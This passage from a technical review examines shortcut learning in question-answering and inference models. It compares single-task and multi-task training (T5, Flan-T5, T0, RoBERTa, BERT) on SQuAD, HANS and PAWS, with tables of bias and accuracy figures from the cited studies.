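T5-Large is the best comparison for both multi-task models, since all three belong to the T5 family and generate their answers. It is especially comparable to Flan-T5-Large because the two are about the same size and were both trained on SQuAD. Flan-T5 had 0.7 points less bias on average and almost the same accuracy on the harder groups, 84.1 percent against 83.7. Its bias was lower mainly on word distance (by 2.8 points), keyword similarity (1.9) and named entities (1.6), but 1.1 points higher on answer length.

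That pattern is what one would expect if training on many tasks weakened SQuAD's shortcuts. But the two models differ in more than the number of tasks:

- Flan-T5 started from the version of T5 with extra training on ordinary text continuation. Mikula and colleagues describe no such step for their T5-Large.
- Google's original T5 weights had labeled tasks, including SQuAD, mixed into their pretraining, whereas the later weights behind T0 and Flan-T5 did not. Mikula and colleagues do not specify which they used, so their single-task T5 may already have had some multi-task training.
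- T5-Large's last stage of training was on SQuAD alone, and Mikula and colleagues stopped it when its SQuAD loss was lowest. Flan-T5 saw SQuAD mixed with everything else.
- There is only one trained model for each training method.

The comparison between T5-Large and T0 has most of these problems too, and T0 is also larger and was not trained on SQuAD. So T0's result supports Mikula and colleagues' cautious conclusion that training on many tasks does not guarantee low bias. It does not show that multi-task training increased T0's bias, because nobody measured the bias of the same T5 model after training on one dataset.

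Longpre and colleagues kept the base model the same in their own comparison, training the 3-billion-parameter T5+LM separately on several collections, including the Flan-T5 mixture and an expanded version of T0's template pool. Without solved examples in the prompt, the model trained on the Flan-T5 mixture averaged 73.8 percent on the familiar tasks, and the model trained on the expanded T0 pool averaged 70.5 percent. In another experiment, they fine-tuned T5 and Flan-T5 on the same individual tasks, including SQuAD version 2, and starting from Flan-T5 gave equal or better results. Computing Prediction bias for the models in either experiment could answer the question about shortcuts, but Longpre and colleagues reported only accuracy and similar scores.

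An easier test would be to compare T0 with T0+, which differs only in being trained on ten more datasets, including SQuAD. If T0+ had much less bias than T0 with the same prompts, familiarity with SQuAD would probably explain much of the difference between T0 and Flan-T5. If its bias were just as high, the cause would more likely be something else in the mixtures or in how the models were trained. The test would still be imperfect, because the other nine datasets include TriviaQA, and the RoBERTa-Large model trained on TriviaQA had an average bias of 9.0 points.

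## Shortcuts shared by different question-answering datasets

Adding a dataset to a training mixture weakens a shortcut only if the new examples contradict it often enough. The share of a mixture on which a shortcut works is the weighted average of its shares in the separate datasets:

*s* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*s*ₙ

Here *s*ᵢ is the share of dataset *i* on which the shortcut gives the right answer, and *w*ᵢ is that dataset's weight in the mixture. In an invented example, a shortcut works on 84 percent of one dataset and 80 percent of another, so it works on between 80 and 84 percent of any mixture of the two. Adding a third dataset where it works on only 30 percent of examples would lower the share to about 65 percent if all three had equal weight, but only to about 79 percent if the third made up 5 percent of the mixture and the other two split the rest equally.

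The formula does not account for the absolute number of counterexamples. A larger mixture contains more of them, and a model might learn from them even if their share stays the same.

### How much the datasets have in common

Wu, Moosavi and colleagues (2020), in *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases*, looked for the same spurious features in five question-answering datasets. They trained four limited models and counted the questions each still answered exactly right. The first was given the passage but no question, the second only the question word, such as "who" or "when", and the third only the sentence of the passage most similar to the question. The fourth was a small, simple network meant to pick up other easy patterns. The table gives the percentage of questions that each of the first three models answered correctly, and the percentage that at least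 one of the four did.

| Dataset | No question | Question word only | Most similar sentence only | At least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 8.8 | 17.9 | 51.9 | 61.9 |
| NaturalQuestions | 38.5 | 47.5 | 51.0 | 64.8 |
| HotpotQA | 18.2 | 26.8 | 56.5 | 74.5 |
| TriviaQA | 26.8 | 29.6 | 41.6 | 58.1 |
| NewsQA | 7.9 | 16.2 | 11.4 | 31.8 |

A correct answer without the question is clear evidence that a model is using a spurious feature, because the input doesn't specify what to look for. The scores for the most similar sentence are weaker evidence, because finding the right sentence and reading it properly is also a valid way to do the task.

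Similar collection methods explain only part of the overlap. According to *MultiQA* (2019), crowd workers wrote SQuAD's questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and NewsQA's about CNN articles, while TriviaQA's questions came from the web. Yet the sentence most similar to the question was enough to answer 41.6 percent of TriviaQA's questions and only 11.4 percent of NewsQA's. NewsQA is harder in general, but not by enough to explain this gap. A BERT model trained on all five datasets answered 46 percent of NewsQA's questions correctly and 78 percent of SQuAD's. A more likely reason is that news articles are longer, so the answer is less often in the sentence most similar to the question.

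*What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020) also found large differences between datasets by training models on partly random answers. With 90 percent of the answers randomized, a model still reached an F1 score of 32.1 on SQuAD, down from 78.5, while the score on TriviaQA fell from 46.8 to zero. The paper concludes that some SQuAD questions are trivially easy. However, the 10 percent of answers that were not randomized amount to thousands of examples, which may have taught the model some real reading comprehension.

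### RoBERTa-Large trained on one dataset at a time

A model doesn't necessarily learn a shortcut that is present in its training data. To test whether models do, Mikula and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large separately on SQuAD, AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. They measured each model's Prediction bias on SQuAD's validation questions, using the same easier and harder groups for all four.

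| Feature | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NaturalQuestions | TriviaQA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 10.9 | 12.4 | 8.2 | 43.2 | 13.6 |
| Word distance | 4.8 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 0.3 |
| Keyword similarity | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 0.6 |
| Matching named entities | 0.9 | 0.0 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Shared words | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.4 |
| Subject position | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
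| Answer position | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 9.0 | 2.2 |
| Harder-group accuracy | 85.4 | 80.7 | 74.9 | 49.9 | 80.4 |

On every feature where the SQuAD model had a gap, at least one of the other models had one too. The TriviaQA model had a larger gap than the SQuAD model on all five of these features, although the difference on word distance was only 0.4 points. Most of the TriviaQA model's high average gap comes from answer length. It got only 21.3 percent of the longer answers exactly right, probably because trivia answers are mostly short names, so its training data had few longer ones. Without answer length, its average gap would be 3.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the SQuAD model.

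The SQuAD model had larger gaps than humans on word distance, keyword similarity and named entities, and AdversarialQA was the only alternative training set that lowered all three. This supports the idea that training on questions written to fool a model discourages that model's shortcuts. But the AdversarialQA model was 4.7 points less accurate on the harder groups, so the SQuAD model would still be the better choice for SQuAD-style questions.

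Training on NaturalQuestions removed the keyword-similarity gap but widened the named-entity gap from 0.9 to 5.4 points. The NaturalQuestions model has a slightly lower average score than the SQuAD model only because of answer length. If only the part of each score above the human level counts, the NaturalQuestions model has the higher average, at 1.1 points compared with 0.9 for the SQuAD model.

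Unfamiliarity with SQuAD alone is not enough to explain T0's gaps of 5.7 points on keyword similarity and 4.3 on shared words. Like T0, the AdversarialQA and NaturalQuestions models had not trained on SQuAD, but their gaps on these two features were between 0.0 and 1.9 points. Unfamiliarity could still matter more for T0, which generates its answers instead of marking them in the passage.

The table may understate how much the other three models rely on shortcuts, because the features and thresholds come from work on SQuAD models.

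Štefánik and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with NewsQA and SearchQA added. They reported the relative drop in accuracy instead of the gap in points. Averaged over shortcuts, RoBERTa-Large had these drops on SQuAD after training on each dataset:

| Training dataset | Average relative drop |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 3.09% |
| SQuAD | 3.17% |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22% |
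| TriviaQA | 15.28% |
| SearchQA | 16.21% |

The order of the first four is uncertain because the paper's appendix gives 3.93 percent for RoBERTa-Large trained on SQuAD, not 3.17, and this difference is larger than the range from AdversarialQA to NaturalQuestions. The drops for TriviaQA and SearchQA are about five times as large as SQuAD's, so a discrepancy of this size can't explain them.

### Why TriviaQA and SearchQA stand out

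TriviaQA and SearchQA use distant supervision, which automatically matches questions with texts containing the answer. Nobody checked that each text supported the answer. For instance, a passage may mention the novelist Jack Higgins without saying that he wrote the book the question asks about.

*On the Robustness of Reading Comprehension Models to Entity Renaming* (Yan, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) tested BERT models, each trained on one dataset, by replacing the name in each answer with another real name throughout the passage. A model that uses the passage to answer should find the new name as easily as the old one. Exact-match accuracy fell from 73.4 to 50.4 percent on TriviaQA and from 69.5 to 50.2 percent on SearchQA. It fell less on the three datasets whose answers people had marked by hand: from 81.2 to 78.8 percent on SQuAD, by 2.3 points on NaturalQuestions, and by 5.1 points on HotpotQA.

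Yan and colleagues suggest that when training passages often lack the evidence for the answer, a model can't learn to find the answer by reading, so it learns to use what it knows about names. Their experiment can't fully separate the effects of training from those of the test data, because they tested each model on the dataset it was trained on. If a test passage also lacks the evidence, a reader would struggle too once the familiar name is gone. The experiments on SQuAD avoid this problem because all the models answer the same questions about the same passages. Together, these results make it likely that poorly matched training passages encourage shortcuts.

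The quality of the examples added to a training mixture therefore matters as well as their variety. Adding TriviaQA and SearchQA to SQuAD would make the mixture more diverse than SQuAD alone, but a model trained on it might rely more on several of SQuAD's shortcuts.

### Choosing a model by its scores on other datasets

Researchers often judge whether a model has avoided shortcuts by testing it out of distribution. However, if the training and test datasets share a shortcut, a model that uses it can score well on both.

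Štefánik and colleagues checked how well such tests identify the models that rely least on shortcuts. They used ten models trained on SQuAD, five of them popular downloads and five they trained themselves. They ranked the models by exact-match accuracy on each of five other datasets, and by average relative drop on five shortcuts (all the features in the earlier table except subject position and answer position). They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the number of model pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. A τ of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

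The table gives the correlation for each test dataset, the model with the highest score on it, and that model's average relative drop.

| Test dataset | Correlation with low reliance | Best-scoring model | Its relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | DeBERTa-v3-Large | 4.07% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | DeBERTa-v3-Large | 4.07% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | T5-Large | 4.65% |
| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 0.70 | ELECTRA-Large and DeBERTa-v3-Large, tied | 3.61% and 4.07% |
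| SearchQA | 0.25 | ELECTRA-Large | 3.61% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | T5-Large | 4.65% |

The correlations come from the paper's figure. The paper's summary table lists 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, although the text describes the values as identical.

Ten models form 45 pairs, so the difference between 0.81 and 0.70 is only two or three pairs, which is weak evidence that TriviaQA is a better test than SQuAD itself. NaturalQuestions and SearchQA clearly differ from the rest. The correlation between two unrelated rankings of ten models has a standard deviation of about 0.25, so neither dataset gave a ranking distinguishable from chance.

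ELECTRA-Large relied least on the shortcuts. Someone choosing a model by its results on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions would have picked T5-Large, which Štefánik and colleagues describe as 23 percent more reliant on shortcuts. The values in their appendix, 4.65 percent for T5-Large and 3.61 percent for ELECTRA-Large, give a difference of 29 percent. Much of this difference comes from answer length, which partly reflects real difficulty. On the other four shortcuts, the average drop is 2.1 percent for T5-Large and 1.8 percent for ELECTRA-Large, a difference of 17 percent.

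Shared shortcuts are only one possible reason for misleading scores. Scores on TriviaQA tracked reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts best, even though training on TriviaQA greatly increased that reliance. If shared shortcuts were the main reason, TriviaQA should have been a poor test. Štefánik and colleagues found no clear relation between a dataset's value for training and its value for testing. They suspect that unusual formatting affects scores on SearchQA, whose passages contain markers between sections, and NaturalQuestions, whose passages contain references within the text. A model could do badly on these datasets because the format is unfamiliar, whatever shortcuts it uses. Training on version 2 of SQuAD, which includes unanswerable questions, may also have affected the downloaded models' scores.

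Averaging over all five datasets didn't solve the problem, as the average had a correlation of 0.76, no better than AdversarialQA alone. An average can also hide failures on particular kinds of example. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found that combining dissimilar examples can create the common pattern in which models with higher in-distribution accuracy also do better out of distribution. That pattern is therefore poor evidence that spurious features do little harm. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), on detecting fake news and sarcasm, recommends testing on at least one other dataset and separately checking that text length doesn't explain the results. For question answering, it likewise makes sense to measure each known shortcut directly as well as testing on other datasets.

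### Higher scores without less bias

Mikula and colleagues found another mismatch between out-of-distribution accuracy and reliance on shortcuts when they tried to remove shortcuts from BERT-Base. They applied LearnedMixin, resampling (repeating examples from the smaller group) and confidence regularization to six features, one at a time. Confidence regularization trains a model to imitate another model's predictions, but with less confidence on examples that are easy for a biased model.

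The table gives the average Prediction bias for the feature each model was meant to stop using, and the change in average F1 score on AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA.

| Method | Prediction bias | Change in F1 on other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7 | – |
| Resampling | 2.9 | −0.45 |
| LearnedMixin | 2.3 | −5.31 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | +2.33 |

The method that reduced bias the most also lowered accuracy on other datasets the most, while the method that improved accuracy hardly changed the bias. When confidence regularization targeted word distance, average F1 rose by 2.8 points, but the Prediction bias for word distance also rose, from 8.6 to 9.7 points.

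Mikula and colleagues infer that the datasets may share biases, so that a model can improve on all of them while still using a shortcut. But imitating another model may improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Wu and colleagues found some evidence for this with a different debiasing method that also uses imitation. The method's gain on unfamiliar datasets disappeared when they trained BERT on NaturalQuestions without the imitation step.

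The word-distance result also calls for caution. Mikula and colleagues chose the method's settings using word distance, judging them partly by out-of-distribution scores, which probably inflated the gain. They trained each model once, so another run might not reproduce the 1.1-point rise in bias. Nearly all the gain came from NaturalQuestions, where F1 rose by 7.5 points, compared with a rise of 1.4 on AdversarialQA and a fall of 0.5 on TriviaQA. NaturalQuestions is also the dataset whose scores had almost no relation to reliance in the 2025 comparison.

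### From single datasets to mixtures

Neither Mikula and colleagues nor Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of question-answering datasets, so applying their results to T0 or Flan-T5 is an inference. The inference is reasonable for word distance, because all four single-dataset models had a larger gap than humans on that feature, and combining the datasets would not obviously remove it. For other features, the result is harder to predict. Training on NaturalQuestions removed the gap on keyword similarity, and training on AdversarialQA removed the gap on named entities. A model trained on both might have neither gap, or a smaller version of each.

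In the closest experiment with a mixture, Wu and colleagues trained BERT on all five datasets in their table together. They expected this model to be less likely to learn shortcuts, because the datasets contain them to different degrees. It averaged 44.1 percent exact match on six unfamiliar datasets, compared with 34.0 percent for BERT trained on NaturalQuestions alone and 25.9 percent for BERT trained on TriviaQA alone, but the mixture also provided far more training examples. Their debiasing methods still added 1.1 to 1.3 points, which might mean that the model had still learned some shortcuts, though the gain could again come from the imitation step. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy, so their results can't show how much the mixture changed the model's reliance on shortcuts.

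Results from sentiment analysis have the same limitation. *SOI Matters* (Yaghoobzadeh, 2025) reports that training on several sentiment datasets improved out-of-distribution performance by up to 7 percent, while training on different tasks together had mixed effects. The improvement could come from relying less on shortcuts, or from shortcuts that also work on the new data.

No study published in 2026 appears to have measured reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts after training on a mixture. The nearest new evidence comes from fact-checking. *Turkish Multimodal Video Fact-Checking* (2026) added outside data to 286 Turkish training examples. Adding 731 translated articles from the fact-checking site Snopes, which kept the labels balanced, made almost no difference. When the researchers added all their outside datasets, for a total of 2,024 examples, the share of true claims that the model recognized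 (its recall) fell from 61.3 to 30.6 percent, while overall accuracy fell only from 76.0 to 74.9 percent. The researchers attribute the drop in recall to a shortcut encouraged by unbalanced data, but they did not measure reliance on a particular feature.

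## The same base model trained on one task and on several

T0 and Flan-T5 differ from the models fine-tuned on SQuAD in much more than the number of training tasks. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) removed most of these differences by training the same pretrained model on one dataset and on several. Adding datasets raised accuracy on the challenge dataset PAWS by up to 10 percentage points, but on HANS it helped only the weaker of two base models.

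According to *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), Rich Caruana's founding paper on multi-task learning gave preliminary evidence that the method avoids spurious correlations, but later results on robustness have been mixed.

### The experiment

Tu and colleagues started from BERT-Base and RoBERTa-Base, which have the same architecture. RoBERTa's pretraining used about ten times as much text. Each multi-task model had a target dataset, on whose task the researchers tested it, and three auxiliary datasets used only in training:

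- With MNLI as the target, the auxiliary datasets were SNLI (an older inference dataset with 549,000 pairs), QQP (364,000) and PAWS (60,000).
- With QQP as the target, they were MNLI (393,000), SNLI and HANS (30,000).

No model trained on the challenge dataset for its own task, but every multi-task model trained on the one for the other task.

The model used the same pretrained network for all the datasets, with a separate output layer for each to turn the network's representation of a sentence pair into a label. The researchers weighted the datasets' losses equally and found that other weights made little difference. They trained each version with five random seeds and reported averages.

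The single-task and multi-task models differed in one setting, the number of examples from the target dataset in each batch, which was 32 for the single-task models and 16 for the multi-task models. If both made the same number of passes through the data, the multi-task models would have had twice as many weight updates involving the target dataset. Longer training also raises accuracy on these challenge datasets, so the extra updates could explain part of the gain.

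### Results on HANS and PAWS

The table gives accuracy in percent. The target was MNLI for the first two rows and QQP for the others. One part of PAWS is based on Quora questions and the other on Wikipedia sentences.

| Test set | BERT-Base, one dataset | BERT-Base, several | RoBERTa-Base, one dataset | RoBERTa-Base, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 84.5 | 83.7 | 87.4 | 86.4 |
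| HANS | 62.5 | 68.2 | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| QQP (in-distribution) | 90.8 | 91.3 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| PAWS (Quora) | 36.1 | 45.9 | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| PAWS (Wikipedia) | 46.9 | 52.0 | 49.6 | 57.7 |

Multi-task training helped both models on both parts of PAWS, but the scores stayed low. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that only 31.3 percent of the Quora pairs are paraphrases. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would therefore score about 69 percent, well above all four models' scores. Always answering "paraphrase" would score about 31 percent, close to BERT's 36.1. A score below 50 percent on this dataset means the model still calls most pairs paraphrases.

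Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, found that fully trained single-task models correctly labeled 90 to 95 percent of the paraphrases in the Quora part. If the same was true of Tu and colleagues' models, then by a rough calculation BERT's accuracy on the pairs where the overlap shortcut fails rose from about 10 to about 25 percent, and RoBERTa's from about 20 to about 33 percent.

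Training on several datasets raised BERT's score on HANS by 5.7 points but lowered RoBERTa-Base's by 1.3. RoBERTa-Large's score also fell, from 77.1 percent to 75.7, though both losses are small relative to the variation between seeds. Tu and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa's pretraining already lets it learn enough from the counterexamples in MNLI. Changing the base model raised HANS scores more than adding datasets did, since RoBERTa-Base trained on MNLI alone beat the multi-task BERT by 5.9 points. Longer training also helped more than adding datasets. An earlier BERT-Base had scored 53.8 percent, and Tu and colleagues reached 62.5 with up to 20 passes through the data instead of the usual three or four. On PAWS, the extra datasets helped more than a change of base model, adding 9.8 points to BERT's score, while switching to RoBERTa-Base added 6.5.

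BERT's gain on HANS is less certain than the paper suggests. The paper gives two different values for the standard deviation of the same single-task average, 0.2 and 3.4 points. The larger value is more plausible, because the scores on individual HANS categories vary by up to 4.9 points. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but with the larger standard deviation it would be about 0.01.

Five runs are also few for this dataset. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the initial weights of the output layer. Accuracy on MNLI stayed between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, but it ranged from 5 to 55 percent on the non-entailment pairs in HANS that contain the same words in a different order. These pairs make up a sixth of HANS, so they alone could move a model's total score by 8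 points. However, each run made only three passes over the training data, and longer runs may vary less.

### The role of minority examples

Both target datasets, MNLI and QQP, contain a few minority examples, which contradict the overlap shortcut. Tu and colleagues counted 727 pairs in MNLI that are not entailments although every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 261, and Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, counted 241. The counts may differ because the three programs matched words differently, but all are less than 0.2 percent of the dataset. QQP has about 240 pairs that use the same words but are not paraphrases.

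To test how much these examples matter in single-task training, Tu and colleagues sorted MNLI's non-entailment pairs by word overlap and removed those with the most overlap first. After they had removed 6.4 percent of the training data, most of the pretrained models performed close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning from the few examples that contradict the shortcut, but hadn't taught them to resist it.

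The researchers then tested whether the same explanation holds for multi-task training. They removed minority examples from QQP (the target) or MNLI (an auxiliary dataset), retrained BERT on the whole mixture, and tested it on the Quora part of PAWS.

| Removed from the mixture | Accuracy on PAWS |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.9% |
| 228 minority examples from QQP | 38.2% |
| 228 random examples from QQP | 44.3% |
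| 727 minority examples from MNLI | 44.3% |
| 727 random examples from MNLI | 45.0% |

Removing 228 of QQP's 364,000 examples lowered the score by 7.7 points, erasing most of multi-task training's 9.8-point advantage over single-task training. MNLI's minority examples contain similar evidence about word overlap, but removing them lowered the score hardly more than removing random examples did. Multi-task training thus seems to help a model learn from counterexamples already in the target dataset, rather than supply the missing rule from other datasets. This may be because the other datasets improve the shared network's representation of sentence structure, so that it needs fewer counterexamples to learn that a change in word order can change the meaning.

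The experiment doesn't include a single-task BERT trained without the same 228 examples. Such a model might well score below 36.1 percent, perhaps as low as the 31 percent it would get by always answering "paraphrase". The multi-task model, at 38.2 percent, would then have an advantage of up to 7 points without any counterexamples in QQP. The minority examples clearly matter, but they may account for less of the gain than it appears from the table.

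Tu and colleagues did not repeat this test for HANS, where the evidence is less direct. Nearly all of BERT's gain was on the general overlap rule, where accuracy rose from 75.8 to 89.5 percent, compared with gains of 2.8 and 0.4 points on the two narrower rules. Of the 727 minority examples in MNLI, 85 percent are of the general kind, so the model improved most where it had the most counterexamples.

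The auxiliary datasets may also have provided counterexamples for HANS. Leaving out QQP lowered BERT's score from 68.2 to 63.2 percent, leaving out PAWS lowered it to 64.6, and leaving out SNLI lowered it only to 66.9. PAWS is a sixth the size of QQP but had nearly as large an effect, as one would expect if its scrambled pairs taught the model directly that shared words aren't enough. However, the scores without QQP and without PAWS vary by more than 3 points between seeds, so the ranking of the three datasets is uncertain. When PAWS was the test, leaving out HANS lowered the score by only 0.6 points, while leaving out MNLI lowered it by 3.6.

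### Other ways to use or add counterexamples

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) showed in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* that a model can improve without any other dataset if the target dataset already has enough counterexamples to learn from. They used a small model to find likely minority examples, which were the ones it got wrong. While training the main model, they blended the internal representation of each ordinary example with that of a minority example with the same label. BERT-Base's accuracy on HANS rose from 62.4 to 75.6 percent, a larger gain than Tu and colleagues got from three extra datasets. T5-Large also improved, from 77.8 to 82.9 percent on HANS and from 50.1 to 63.9 percent on PAWS.

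Adding counterexamples directly can have a much larger effect. When Zhang and colleagues added about 12,000 PAWS training pairs to QQP, BERT's accuracy on the Quora part of PAWS rose from 33 to 85 percent, with no loss on QQP. McCoy and colleagues added examples built from the HANS templates to MNLI, and accuracy on HANS improved. To check whether the models had only memorized the templates, they also tested BERT on sentences about comparisons, which HANS does not contain. Accuracy improved greatly on short sentences but only modestly on long ones.

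Adding data without counterexamples can instead make a model rely more on a spurious feature. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned versions of Llama-2-7B on MNLI, then trained them further on machine-written pairs selected so that all the entailments had full word overlap and none of the other pairs did. Accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the overlap rule fell toward zero. Machine-written pairs without this selection did not consistently make the models worse.

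The effect of multi-task training also depends on the auxiliary task and on how much opportunity the model has to use shortcuts. In *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023) trained BERT on a target task while also training it to fill in hidden words in that task's texts. On a small dataset of toxic comments, accuracy on the group of examples the model handled worst rose from 51.6 to 58.3 percent, though with a spread of about 6 points between seeds. An equivalent experiment with images of birds showed no gain.

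The results became steadier when Kulkarni and colleagues also penalized large values in the last layer that the tasks share. Worst-group accuracy on MNLI, for example, rose from 67.6 to 69.7 percent. They argue that a model with enough capacity can keep a shortcut for one task alongside the features it needs for another, whereas a restricted shared layer favors features that serve both. This makes it less likely that sharing weights alone will push a large model away from shortcuts. Experiments on synthetic tasks have even found that multi-task training can increase reliance on shortcuts.

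### Accuracy on a challenge dataset and reliance on a shortcut

Tu and colleagues report a single accuracy for both halves of HANS. This can hide the pattern that McCoy and colleagues found, in which models label nearly all the entailment pairs correctly and most of the non-entailment pairs incorrectly. BERT's overall accuracy of 52.4 percent in *UNMASK* (2026), for example, came from such a split.

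Bandel and colleagues instead measured the gap between the two halves, using only the pairs that test the general overlap rule. After one pass through MNLI, BERT-Base was right on 97.3 percent of the entailments and 3.6 percent of the other pairs. After six passes, the figures were 62.0 and 43.5 percent. The gap fell from 93.7 to 18.5 points, so the model relied much less on word overlap, but average accuracy rose by only about 2 points because it got many more of the entailments wrong. A gain in total accuracy, like the one Tu and colleagues found, therefore doesn't show how much reliance on word overlap fell.

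Even separate scores for the two halves don't isolate reliance on the shortcut. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) tested MNLI-trained models on two sets of pairs with high word overlap, HANS and a set of MNLI validation pairs in which more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words occur in the premise. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | MNLI pairs, entailment | MNLI pairs, non-entailment |
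|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 99.2 | 12.9 | 96.4 | 82.5 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 99.9 | 56.2 | 97.1 | 93.6 |

RoBERTa-Large appears to rely heavily on word overlap when tested on HANS but hardly at all when tested on the MNLI pairs. Joshi and colleagues point out that HANS also requires knowledge of constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive ("The senators were helped by the managers") and adverbs like "probably". A model may fail on these because it hasn't learned how they affect entailment. BERT's gain from multi-task training could also reflect better knowledge of grammar, as well as less reliance on overlap.

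The MNLI pairs probably understate RoBERTa-Large's reliance on overlap. Up to a fifth of the hypothesis's words can be absent from the premise, and one of them may be "not", which lets a model find the right answer with the negation shortcut. The pairs also come from the same source as the training data. The model's true reliance on overlap probably lies between the estimates from the two sets.

There is also a difficulty with the idea of reliance itself. Joshi and colleagues distinguish two probabilities:

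- The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if the feature changed.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

An irrelevant feature, such as the director's name in a film review, has low sufficiency and low necessity. Word overlap also has low sufficiency, but its necessity is high because replacing a shared word often turns an entailment into something else. Even a careful reader has to pay attention to overlap, so a good model should not ignore it altogether.

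Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-Large only on high-overlap pairs, with equal numbers of each label so that overlap could not predict the answer. The model still did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially entailments, which often require world knowledge. When they instead trained it only on pairs with an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks at the end of the hypothesis, accuracy hardly differed between pairs with and without the marks. A gap between two groups of examples can therefore come from too little training on one of them, even if the feature that separates them did not predict the label in the training data. This could also apply to T0's gaps on SQuAD.

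### How far the results apply to instruction tuning

Tu and colleagues' mixtures cover only two tasks, both of which compare a pair of sentences. T0 and Flan-T5 trained on dozens of datasets or more, many with little connection to inference or paraphrase. Tu and colleagues' models also had at most about 355 million parameters, far fewer than T0. Within their experiments, the gain on HANS had already disappeared with RoBERTa.

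Another difference is that the target dataset was always part of the mixture, so its minority examples were available, and training was long enough to learn from them. BERT needed more than 15 passes through MNLI before its training loss on these examples came close to zero. A model trained on hundreds of datasets may see each example far fewer times, which could make the few minority examples in any one dataset less useful.

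Tu and colleagues' models also received no instructions. Each dataset had its own output layer, so a model could apply a different rule to each. Instruction tuning uses the same output format for every task and describes each task in words. These descriptions might help a model choose the intended rule, but Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, found that such descriptions help only sometimes. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model LLaMA 3.1 on 200 arithmetic examples that could be solved either by adding 2 to the first number or by subtracting 2 from the second. Adding a sentence to each training example to say which number mattered raised accuracy from 34.7 to 51.6 percent when the second number mattered, but lowered it from 65.3 to 54.2 percent when the first did. Similar instructions helped the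 model resist misleading suggestions in medical cases, but didn't help it classify toxic comments. However, Gao and colleagues left the instruction out at test time, while T0 and Flan-T5 normally receive one.

The same mechanism could explain why Flan-T5 had a lower Prediction bias on SQuAD than T5-Large. Flan-T5 may have learned from the counterexamples in SQuAD while the other tasks improved its general ability. T0 was not trained on SQuAD, so it could not benefit in this way.

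## When multi-task training adds spurious features

Tu and colleagues found that extra datasets could make a model more accurate on PAWS, but extra tasks can also give a model new spurious features to rely on. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* that a shared model has to represent every feature that any of its tasks needs, so a feature needed for one task is also available to the others, for which it may be spurious.

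Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to recognize cows and to classify scenes, so it has to represent both the animal and the background. If most cows in the training pictures stand in pastures, the labels "cow" and "pasture" tend to occur together, and the model can use the background to guess the animal. It will then make mistakes on pictures of cows beside rivers. Hu and colleagues use the term "label-label confounder" for something that creates a correlation between two tasks' labels that changes between training and use.

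### Two tasks with correlated labels

The simplest case has two tasks, A and B, whose labels are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The labels agree with probability *m*. Each task has one feature of its own, *a* for task A and *b* for task B, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1 centred on that task's label. The best possible prediction of A's label from both features follows in three steps:

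1. The density of *a* is proportional to eᵃ if A's label is +1 and to e⁻ᵃ if it is −1. The ratio is e²ᵃ, so *a* adds 2*a* to the log-odds of +1.
2. If A's label is +1, B's label is +1 with probability *m* and −1 with probability 1 − *m*. The density of *b* is then proportional to *m*eᵇ + (1 − *m*)e⁻ᵇ. If A's label is −1, the two probabilities swap places.
3. Once A's label is fixed, *a* and *b* are independent, so their contributions add up:

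log-odds = 2*a* + ln{[*m*eᵇ + (1 − *m*)e⁻ᵇ] / [(1 − *m*)eᵇ + *m*e⁻ᵇ]}

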